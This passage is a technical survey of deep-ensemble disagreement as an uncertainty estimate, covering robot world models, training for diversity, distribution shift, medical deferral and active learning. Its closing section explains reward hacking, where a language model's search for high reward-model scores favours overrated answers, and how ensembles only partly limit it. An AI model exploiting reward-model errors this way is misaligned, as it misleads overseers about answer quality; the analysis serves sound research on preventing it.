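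This explains the agreement only if the trained networks are smooth, which the proof assumes. The explanation also covers predictions for nodes but not for whole graphs such as molecules, where the ensembles also gained little. The largest improvement, 14%, came on a dataset where neighbouring nodes often differ, which is some evidence for the explanation.

### A robot on a slippery floor

A world model predicts what will happen if a robot takes an action, and the robot uses it to plan. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement reveals when such a model is no longer reliable. Their model uses an existing image encoder, which turns each camera frame into a list of numbers and does not change during training. A smaller network, the predictor, predicts the next encoded frame from the last three and the robot's next action.

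They trained three predictors for a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. To measure errors in physical terms, they trained another small model to read the block's position from the encoded frames. They then ran 200 pairs of simulations, with each pair identical until they changed something in one of the two.

When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal value, more than any change in friction did.

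Disagreement was more useful when nothing had changed. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with the error was 0.56. But a robot usually plans several steps ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into it, and by the fifteenth step the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

The encoded frames contained some evidence of the slippery floor. A simple classifier given a slippery sequence and a normal one could tell which was which about 77% of the time. But the predictors made almost no use of the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the predictors' error in the encoded frames by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by between 6% and 65%, so the predictors did use the earlier frames for other information.

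The predictors all made the same kind of error on the slippery floor because their training data contained only one level of friction. At that level, the current frame and the robot's action nearly determine the next frame, so the predictors could do well without learning how the block's recent motion affects what it does next.

Khan and Šiljak argue, without testing it, that a more diverse ensemble would not fix this, because none of its members would have learned to recognise the change. Random prior functions might add disagreement, but that disagreement would rise on the slippery floor only if the frames there looked different from those in training. Training with varied friction would probably help here, though the next change might involve something else that was constant in the training data.

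The experiment covers only one task and three predictors, which received about 5% of the original model's training. Better-trained predictors might disagree by different amounts. But removing the block's motion had just as little effect on the fully trained original.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

Developers have also tried to make members disagree by changing what training rewards. A simple way is to train all the members together to minimise

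$$\text{average loss} - \beta \times \text{Jensen gap}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary independent training, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ensemble loss itself. Values in between reward disagreement less than $\beta = 1$ does, and negative values penalise it.

In 2023, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers using this formula and three others that measure disagreement differently. Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in 29%. Penalising disagreement left accuracy the same or better in 74% of ensembles of large networks.

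The table gives their results for ensembles of three large networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.16% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0 | 71.49% |
| −0.1 | 71.37% |

Training for more disagreement hurts large networks because most of their predictions are already correct and confident. Suppose four networks each give the true class a probability of 0.98, so the ensemble's log loss is 0.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the networks can disagree widely only if some of the probabilities fall much lower. If two rise to 1 and two fall to 0.7, the average is 0.85 and the log loss is 0.16. More disagreement would help on cases that the ensemble gets wrong, but restricting it to those cases would require knowing in advance which they were.

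Predicted numbers have no such ceiling, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement could help even large networks when they predicted numbers.

They also tried to get disagreement without making the members worse. They formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks, mostly combining different designs. At the same average member loss, mixed-design ensembles did slightly better than single-design ones. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which gave very similar predictions. A developer choosing from a collection of image classifiers would therefore usually do better to prioritize accuracy over variety.

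### Disagreement that cancels out

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared joint training at $\beta = 1$ with independent training for eight network designs on ImageNet. Independent training was better for all eight. Five ResNet-18 networks reached an accuracy of 68.10% when trained independently and 62.74% when trained together. For SqueezeNet, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%.

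Training members together can make them disagree without improving the ensemble. Suppose two networks both predict 10 for some case. If one moves to 5 and the other to 15, their average is still 10. Their disagreement rises from 0 to 25, but their average squared error also rises by 25, so the ensemble loss stays the same and training doesn't penalise the shifts. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

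To test this, they trained ensembles to predict numbers on four datasets. From each member's predictions they subtracted a constant shift, the amount by which that member was typically above or below the ensemble. This leaves the averaged prediction unchanged. At $\beta = 1$ it removed about half the disagreement. Dropping random members also increased the error sharply, because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled.

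Shifts that cancel don't make the average worse, so they can't by themselves explain the lower accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues argue that training together reduces the loss on the training data without producing much useful variety. In their image experiments, the difference between training and test loss was larger than for independent networks. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the shifts cause the poor results on new data. The poor results usually appeared only as $\beta$ approached 1, so they suggest that a smaller reward may still be worth trying.

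### Later attempts

A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), reports that independently trained networks differ much more than the members of several ensembles that require less computation. For example, Monte Carlo dropout's predictions are all similar because they come from variations on one trained network. BatchEnsemble saves computation by sharing most weights between members, and its members compute nearly the same function. The survey describes increasing diversity among networks that share most of their layers as an active area of research.

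Repulsive ensembles, introduced in 2021, add a term to training that pushes the members apart while they fit the data. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that this term usually acts on the functions the networks compute rather than on their weights, because networks with different weights can make the same predictions.

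Training members on different data may sometimes make them disagree more than explicitly rewarding disagreement does. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared several ways of making ensemble members represent patients' histories differently. Training each member on a resampled set of patients increased the study's diversity score by 0.082, compared with 0.035 for a form of dropout. Penalties meant to increase disagreement also did less than resampling, so the researchers chose resampling. However, a higher diversity score doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are more accurate, and resampling made the predictions worse in the original deep ensemble experiments.

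A developer can check whether the members still disagree as training continues. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) reports that ensemble diversity collapsed during training and proposes a measure that makes the collapse easier to see.

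## What tests under distribution shift have found

Since training settings affect how much an ensemble's members disagree, disagreement does not necessarily rise when the ensemble's errors do. Researchers test this by training networks on one kind of data and testing them on another, such as blurred photographs, a warmer climate or cars of a new shape. Disagreement often rises on the new data, but it can rise by much less than the error. In image classification, it has added little to the uncertainty already present in each member's predictions.

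### Ways to score an uncertainty estimate

Researchers can't observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they compare uncertainty estimates with errors over many cases. The same estimates can score well on one measure and badly on another.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, of the lesions it gives an 80% chance of being malignant, 80% are malignant. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by the probability of the predicted class and averages the gaps between that probability and the share of correct predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at probability 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 at probability 0.6 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$.

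A model that gives every patient the overall rate of a disease can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between patients. On one of Vieira and colleagues' graph datasets, a constant forecast had a calibration error of 0.000, while the deep ensemble's was 0.077. The ensemble was still much more useful, with a log loss of 0.367 compared with 0.525 for the constant forecast.

For numerical predictions, researchers often check coverage, the share of true values that fall inside intervals meant to contain, say, 95% of them. Good overall coverage can hide failures on the hardest cases. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues studied networks that replace slow engineering simulations, including simulated car crashes, in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026). With a version of Monte Carlo dropout and rescaled intervals, 98% of the displacements at selected points in the car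 fell inside the 95% intervals. But in two of the seven test crashes, the error was 1.77 times as large as in the other five, while the predicted uncertainty was lower, at 0.83 times the level in the other five.

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of cases by uncertainty matches their order by error. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten doesn't change the correlation, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough.

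Detection scores measure how well uncertainty separates shifted cases from ordinary ones. The most common is the probability that a random shifted case has higher uncertainty than a random ordinary case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This score doesn't measure how much uncertainty rises under shift, so detection could be perfect even if errors doubled and disagreement rose by only 1%, provided disagreement hardly varied among the ordinary cases. A harmless change can also raise disagreement, as new lighting did in Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment.

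Log loss and the Brier score depend on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the probabilities, so a better score can come from either. On another of Vieira and colleagues' datasets, replacing one network with an ensemble made the predictions more accurate and lowered the log loss from 0.868 to 0.749, but it nearly doubled the calibration error, from 0.137 to 0.266.

### How deep ensembles became a standard method

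In the paper that introduced the standard method for deep ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Every answer would be wrong, so a good method should have given uncertain predictions. As they added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose much faster than it did with Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave almost certain predictions for some letters. They found the same pattern with networks trained on pictures of digits and tested on pictures of objects.

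Another test mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence level. Even when that level was high, many of dropout's predictions were wrong, while the ensemble's were much more reliable. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Disagreement can't reveal this error because the networks share it.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, using images, text and clicks on advertisements. The researchers corrupted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased, but they held up best for ensembles of ten networks. Ensembles of up to 50 did better still, though five networks gave most of the benefit.

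Temperature scaling, which takes less computation than an ensemble, adjusts a single network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary images, but its calibration got much worse when the images were heavily corrupted. On the advertising data, its Brier score was worse than the unadjusted network's. The held-out data came from the same source as the training data, so they couldn't be used to measure how overconfident the network would be on data from other sources.

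Other methods beat ensembles in some comparisons. An approximate Bayesian method did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, though Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it to work on larger problems. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles on the most heavily altered advertising data. Deep ensembles still did well enough overall that later researchers commonly treated them as the baseline to outperform.

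Both papers mainly examined the averaged prediction, whose uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. They therefore did not show how much of the rise in uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs came from disagreement and how much from the individual networks becoming less certain.

### Holding the members' own uncertainty fixed

In 2022, Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement in an ensemble carries information about unfamiliar images beyond the members' average uncertainty. If it does, disagreement should be higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones even when the members are, on average, equally unsure about both. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks of the same design. The shifted images included new photographs collected by the original procedure, photographs of the same classes from another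 source, and digitally corrupted versions of the originals.

Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on shifted and ordinary images. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that a dataset contains clear and unclear images, and the shift changes only their proportions.

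| | Members' average uncertainty | Disagreement | Share of ordinary images | Share of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.05 | 0.01 | 90% | 60% |
| Unclear images | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10% | 40% |

Mean disagreement rises from 0.019 to 0.046, and the members' average uncertainty rises by the same factor, from 0.095 to 0.23. A developer who looked only at the individual networks' probabilities would therefore have noticed the shift just as easily.

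Exact Bayesian inference behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5 and then predicted values between −5 and 0. The posterior variance was much higher in the region without data, even when they compared predictions with the same noise. They concluded that the members of a deep ensemble are not true posterior samples. This conclusion fits the later theory on how training determines the members' spread.

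Among images with the same average uncertainty, the ensemble may still be more likely to misclassify those with more disagreement. Abe and colleagues didn't settle this, because they compared shifted images with ordinary ones. Their result does mean that if the networks are more overconfident on shifted images, disagreement won't help detect it. An image that the networks classify with misplaced confidence will tend to have as little disagreement as an ordinary image with the same confidence.

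### A larger network instead of several

Disagreement is the amount by which averaging lowers the Brier score, calculated as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. One equation in the 2022 paper reverses this subtraction, but the appendix has it right. Abe and colleagues asked whether a single larger network would bring similar gains on the same images.

One study compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single larger network. The two had similar Brier scores, about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on one small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as the researchers would expect from comparing two ensembles, or two single networks, of similar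 quality. The images on which small networks disagree are thus largely the ones on which a larger network does better.

They also tested whether ensembles handle shifted data unusually well. A single network's score on ordinary images closely predicts its score on shifted ones, so plotting one score against the other gives points near a line. They drew this line using 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, and found that ensembles lay on it too. This held for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score, including for ensembles that combined different designs. An ensemble does better than its average member on shifted images, but no better than a single network that is equally good on ordinary ones.

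Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy corruption. This is compatible with the result of Abe and colleagues, who chose a network that matched an ensemble, because doubling a network's size doesn't ensure that it will do so. Abe and colleagues acknowledged that such a network can be hard to train and still recommended ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. They expected their results to depend on the use of very large networks and did not extend them to ensembles of decision trees.

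### El Niño in a warming climate

McAfee and Barnes instead examined whether disagreement rises when forecasts get worse. They used climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. Each network used three months of ocean temperature, ocean heat and wind to predict the state of the tropical Pacific for each of the next 24 months, choosing among four categories from La Niña, the cold phase, to El Niño.

The researchers trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, on data from 1850–1949, 1850–2024 and 1850–2098, and tested all three on 25 simulations held out of training. They subtracted the average warming from the data, so the shift came from changes in variability, such as larger temperature swings in the eastern Pacific.

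On test data from 1850–1949, performance improved with ensemble size up to about 10 to 20 networks and then levelled off, roughly as the formula for the variance of an average implies. Disagreement was lowest in the ensemble with the most training data and highest in the one with the least, as expected of a measure of missing knowledge.

In the simulated future, the networks' average log loss began to rise in the early to mid-twenty-first century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. Both rose much more in the two ensembles trained without data from the future climate than in the one trained with it. So disagreement rose with the error and also showed which ensembles lacked the relevant training data.

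The members' average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, was a poor guide to forecast error. It rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead, but beyond about ten months it fell slightly while the errors grew. Averaged over all 24 months, it hardly changed. A single network's long-range predictions would have become slightly more confident as they became less accurate.

McAfee and Barnes warn that disagreement measures the improvement from averaging, not the error. Disagreement grew most for the shortest forecasts, while the log loss increased proportionally more for some forecasts five to ten months ahead. Disagreement also rose by similar amounts regardless of the Pacific's initial state, although forecasts that started from La Niña deteriorated most. Disagreement cannot reveal a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs if the distribution of the inputs stays the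 same.

Averaging also showed a limit on the ordinary test data. Within about three months, each ensemble was more accurate than its best member but could have a worse log loss. The individual networks were well calibrated, so averaging made the predicted class right more often without raising its probability to match. The average of the two doctors' probabilities was likewise too low when their independent tests agreed. Temperature scaling largely corrected the ensembles' underconfidence.

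### Following the error and adding information

The image experiments and the El Niño study are consistent with each other. McAfee and Barnes show that disagreement can follow the error, and Abe and colleagues show that it can do so without adding information beyond the individual networks' probabilities. In the invented example of clear and unclear images, disagreement more than doubles under the shift. If errors are more common on unclear images, this increase is a valid warning, but it adds nothing because the members' average uncertainty gives the same warning.

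Long-range El Niño forecasts are the stronger evidence that disagreement can add information, because the members' average uncertainty moved in the wrong direction there. McAfee and Barnes found that disagreement and average entropy were moderately correlated in short forecasts, but the correlation weakened and then reversed in longer ones. Noise in the outcomes probably explains much of the difference from image classification. Most photographs of cats and lorries have one clear label, so when a network is unsure about one, the image is usually hard for networks of that kind and the others disagree about it too. Even a perfect model would be unsure about El Niño a year ahead, so a network's uncertainty is weak evidence of whether it has learned the right pattern.

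This reversal makes the study's result harder to interpret. Networks that all give each of four categories a probability near 25% cannot disagree by much, while networks with more confident forecasts can. Unlike the image experiments, the study did not hold average entropy fixed, so some of the rise in disagreement may have come from the forecasts becoming more confident. Its clearest results are averages over years and simulations, so they support using disagreement to detect a deteriorating forecasting system more than using it to decide which individual forecasts to trust.

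### Cars of an unfamiliar shape

Tangsali and colleagues directly compared an ensemble's disagreement with the size of its errors. They trained networks to predict air pressure and friction over a car's surface, using 3,252 designs of fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear. They then tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a stepped rear) and 100 estate cars, whose rear is more upright and differs more from a fastback's.

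The ensemble had five members. One alternative was Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes through a single network. The other was a single network with a Gaussian process as its last stage, which produced a measure of distance from the training data and a learned estimate of the remaining error.

Even on new fastbacks, the ensemble's disagreement was far too small to serve as a margin of error, and its 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values. Squared errors were on average about nine times the variance of the members' predictions. Estimating a variance from only five members inflates that ratio somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain it. The simulations contain no randomness, so the rest cannot come from noise in the outcomes, and most of it must be error that the five networks share.

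The researchers then multiplied the predicted uncertainties by constants fitted on 100 other fastbacks. This raised the ensemble's coverage to 95% on fastbacks. Its coverage stayed at about 95% on notchbacks and estates, which was better than either alternative. But coverage doesn't measure how large the misses are, and for pressure, the errors on estates grew much more than the uncertainty did.

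| Method | Detection of notchbacks | Detection of estates | Growth in uncertainty on estates | Growth in error on estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 1.108 | 1.346 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 1.029 | 1.183 |
| Gaussian process | 0.514 | 0.719 | 1.039 | 1.235 |

The ensemble's pressure uncertainty was 11% higher on estates than on fastbacks, while its pressure error was 35% higher. Multiplying the uncertainty by a constant can't correct this, because it would raise the uncertainty on both body styles by the same factor. All three methods had this weakness, and none could reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks.

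The ensemble was the best at detecting estate cars, but not at finding errors within a car. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error across points on the surface was about 0.55 for the ensemble and 0.56 for dropout, but more than 0.70 for the Gaussian process. Much of that advantage came from the Gaussian process's learned estimate of the remaining error, which the ensemble lacked. The correlation fell to about 0.61 when only the uncertainty based on distance from the training data was used. A developer who wants to know which part of a prediction to distrust may therefore do better with one network trained to estimate its own error than with an ensemble of five networks without that training.

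Engineers usually care less about the pressure at each point than about total drag, which they get by adding up the forces over the surface. If they treat the errors at different points as independent, the errors mostly cancel in the sum and the drag seems almost certain. The researchers instead calculated drag from each member's predictions and measured how much the results differed. This gave an uncertainty 15 to 22 times larger, because one network's errors at different points tend to go in the same direction.

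Even this larger figure did not consistently identify the cars with the largest drag errors. Tangsali and colleagues note that part of the error was a bias shared across the predictions, which ranking cars by uncertainty cannot reveal.

### Other recent comparisons

Results from other 2026 studies are mixed and seem to depend a good deal on the kind of data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the 2019 image test with the strongest corruptions. A single network was right 56% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.32. Deep ensembles were the most accurate, the best calibrated and the best at detecting out-of-distribution images. Monte Carlo dropout gave some of the same benefits with less computation, while BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network.

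*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found smaller differences between methods on tabular data, and a different ranking. The methods mostly tied on ordinary data, and their uncertainty estimates differed more under a shift towards extreme values. On the shifted version of one dataset, deep ensembles had the highest epistemic uncertainty but BatchEnsemble did better on every uncertainty score, so more disagreement on unfamiliar data does not by itself mean a better estimate.

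Graph networks also gained little from averaging under shift. Vieira and colleagues tested their networks on shifted data for two of their datasets, and the errors were larger. The ensemble members still agreed closely, and averaging them improved on a single network by less than 3%. On ordinary data, increasing the ensemble from five networks to ten barely changed the results.

Accurate networks can also agree too closely on data similar to their training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), nine of ten networks had errors of about 2.5% on new simulations of a car's bumper beam, roughly half the error of a network trained with dropout. The tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. The researchers kept it, reasoning that the method relies on such disagreement, but the ensemble's intervals were still much too narrow. A badly trained network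 can also disagree with the others where they are right, which increases the spread without showing where they are wrong.

Most of these comparisons cover a narrow range of alternatives. According to *probly*, earlier benchmarks each use one way of representing uncertainty, so they rarely compare ensembles with methods such as conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to set the width of its intervals.

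*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) finds that when training data is scarce, scores vary so much that comparisons between two methods become unreliable. A hospital with a few hundred labelled photographs could find that an ensemble beats dropout on one sample of patients but does worse on another, so it would need to repeat the comparison on several samples before choosing a method.

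## Acting on disagreement in high-stakes systems

Disagreement can be useful even when it rises by less than the error does, if someone acts on it. A hospital can ask its doctors to check the scans on which an ensemble's members disagree. A company can train a language model to avoid answers on which several scoring models disagree. The second use is harder because training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, including those that are scored highly by mistake, while the hospital's rule doesn't change the scans.

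### Sending disputed cases to a person

In deferral, also called selective prediction, a system answers some cases and passes the rest to a person. An ensemble can defer every case on which its disagreement exceeds a threshold. The developer uses held-out labelled cases to choose a threshold that leaves few errors below it without putting too many cases above it.

Suppose an ensemble reads 1,000 scans and gets 60 of them wrong, an error rate of 6%. The hospital sends the 100 scans with the most disagreement to a radiologist, and 30 of the errors are among them. The ensemble's error rate on the other 900 is 3.3%. If the hospital had chosen 100 scans at random, it would have removed about six errors and left the rate at about 6%.

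Suppose the members agree on 25 of the remaining 30 errors. If the hospital sends another 50 scans for review and catches the other five, the error rate on the last 850 falls only to 2.9%. Reviewers found one error per three or four scans in the first 100, but only one per ten in the next 50. The members disagree as little on the last 25 errors as on hundreds of correct readings, so no practical threshold catches them.

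Results for patients also depend on how accurately the radiologist reads the scans she receives, and scans on which the networks disagree may be hard for people too. If she misreads 10 of the first 100, the hospital makes 40 errors in total, or 4%. Deferral doesn't reduce the total number of errors if she misreads 30.

Deferral can raise the error rate on the cases the system keeps. If the 100 most disputed scans had contained only three errors, the rate on the rest would have risen to 6.3%. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested deferral on intensive-care data with several models, not specifically ensembles. They found that deferral could substantially worsen performance even when the models did well on standard measures. A developer should therefore check the error rate on the retained cases directly.

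### A threshold that did not transfer

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid. They trained a deep ensemble of five networks. The system sent an image to a radiologist if the networks' disagreement, measured by mutual information, was above a threshold, or if the average probability of cancer was intermediate. Otherwise, it suggested a biopsy when that probability was high and no biopsy when it was low.

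On 5,000 images from the dataset used to develop it, the system recommended a biopsy for 60%, suggested no biopsy for 9% and sent 31% to a radiologist. It suggested no biopsy for only 14 of the 3,574 malignant images. With the same networks and thresholds, it sent 83.7% of 614 images from another dataset to a radiologist, and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

The system was at least cautious, since it withheld most of its suggestions on images where its probabilities were unreliable. But it would have saved the radiologists little work, and choosing better thresholds would require labelled images from the new source.

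On the original data, the variance of the members' predictions and the probability of the predicted class also ranked errors better than mutual information did. This fits the earlier finding that disagreement between image classifiers adds little to the uncertainty in their probabilities.

### Checking a commercial detector

About 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 were for radiology, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Hospitals use many of these tools with little monitoring, and they usually can't see how a commercial tool works or retrain it with new random seeds.

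Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tried to monitor, from outside, an FDA-cleared tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. They trained five networks of different designs on public head scans to do the same job, then counted how many of the five agreed with the tool on each new scan. This differs slightly from measuring disagreement among the five networks.

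| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

If radiologists had rechecked every scan on which at least one network disagreed, they would have rechecked 45% of the scans and found 77% of the detector's errors. All five networks agreed with the detector on the other 138 errors. The published counts imply that 117 of these were missed haemorrhages. Fang and colleagues report that the unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding, and they warn that full agreement could give doctors false confidence in such cases.

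Rechecking 45% of scans is a lot of work, so the paper proposes a rule that flags fewer. If the detector reports a bleed, the rule flags the scan when at most two networks agree. If it reports no bleed, the rule flags the scan only when none agree.

The value of this rule depends on how common bleeding is. When the detector reported no bleed, the rule improved accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms where 30% of patients had one, and 1.1% of cases were reviewed unnecessarily. Where only 5% had one, the improvement was 0.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%. A threshold that suits a hospital's wards may therefore waste time in its outpatient clinic. These figures are based on past scans and the assumption that radiologists correct every flagged error, so results in real care could be worse.

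Reviewers can also use disagreement to decide which parts of a case to check. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* compared several speech-recognition models on medical recordings and flagged words on which few of them agreed. About 56% of the flagged high-risk words were real errors. The recordings were clear and had only one speaker, so the results may differ for a conversation in a busy clinic.

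### Models from cross-validation folds

Many medical researchers already have several trained networks because they use cross-validation to estimate accuracy. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts, then test each network on the part left out of its training. They can then average the five networks' predictions without any extra training, and the disagreement among those predictions seems to provide an uncertainty estimate as well.

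*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ensemble built by cross-validation is not a deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same data. The paper examines 14 studies of medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours. Ten reported using a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used cross-validation.

When five networks are each trained without a different part of the data, they can disagree because of what was left out. For example, if all the patients with a rare tumour are in one part, the network trained without that part may disagree with the other four about such tumours, even though a network trained on all the data would have learned to outline them.

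Kirscher and colleagues compared five fold networks with a deep ensemble of five on three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. Each cell below gives the value for the fold networks, then the value for the deep ensemble, both multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the experts' outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
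| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Error on retained cases, averaged over thresholds (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Match between uncertainty and the experts' disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

They recommend deep ensembles for deferral and fold networks for predicting where experts will draw different outlines. The evidence for better calibration is fairly strong, since the difference was statistically significant on all three datasets. The evidence for better deferral is weaker, because the differences in error on retained cases were small and none was significant. Under distribution shift, neither type of ensemble was consistently better.

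The deep ensemble's members also had 25% more training data than the fold networks, which may explain part of their advantage. Jain and Bates count variation between training sets as part of epistemic uncertainty, and a deep ensemble can't measure it. Fold networks capture some of this variation, but only for training sets smaller than the hospital's full dataset. Researchers should at least report which kind of ensemble they used, and choose a new threshold if they switch.

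### Choosing which cases to label

A developer with 100,000 unlabelled photographs may be able to pay experts to label only 1,000. She can train an ensemble on a small labelled set, ask the experts to label the photographs on which its members disagree most, retrain the ensemble and repeat. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) traces this idea to a 1992 paper on "query by committee" by Seung and colleagues. Krogh and Vedelsby also proposed a version, the "active learning" in the title of their paper on the ambiguity decomposition.

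Disagreement is a better guide than total uncertainty for choosing which cases to label. Suppose two models are equally credible, and both give a lesion a 50% probability of being malignant. Labeling it won't help the developer choose between the models. If they give another lesion probabilities of 10% and 90%, their average is again 50%, but a malignant label makes the second model nine times as credible as the first.

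This method rarely selects a photograph that every member confidently misclassifies, so the developer should spend part of her budget on photographs chosen at random. In the hospital example, a random sample of 100 scans from the 900 that the ensemble kept would contain 3.3 errors on average, including 2.8 on which all the members agreed. Random checks can find errors that no disagreement threshold would catch, and the labels give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

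Labelling the cases on which an ensemble's members disagree does not always work better than labelling random ones. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose training examples for models that score a language model's answers. This method did no better than random choice, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the error.

### Searching for a high score

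Companies use such scoring models, called reward models, to train language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

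Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If the search continues long enough, the score often keeps rising while the true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Averaging several reward models helps, but a search that selects answers by the averaged score still favours those that the average overrates. Jensen's inequality doesn't prevent this. It holds for every answer, including the selected one, but it only compares the average with its members on the same answer. A search with a single reward model would often have selected a different answer, so the inequality doesn't compare the results of the two searches.

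Suppose all the answers to a question are equally good, and each reward model's errors are normally distributed with variance 1. The errors on different answers are independent, but any two models' errors on the same answer have a correlation of 0.6. The table gives the expected amount by which the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality.

| Answers compared | One model | Average of five models | Average of unlimited models |
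|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.67 | 2.51 |

An ensemble of infinitely many models choosing among 1,000 answers overrates its choice by as much as a single model choosing among 100. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have averaged out, and the ensemble would not have overrated its choice.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit for errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the averaged score has error variance $v$ and the search compares $K$ answers, then

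$$\text{expected overrating of the chosen answer} \le \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to the question, since such an error can't change which answer is chosen. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ answers, is at most twice the limit.

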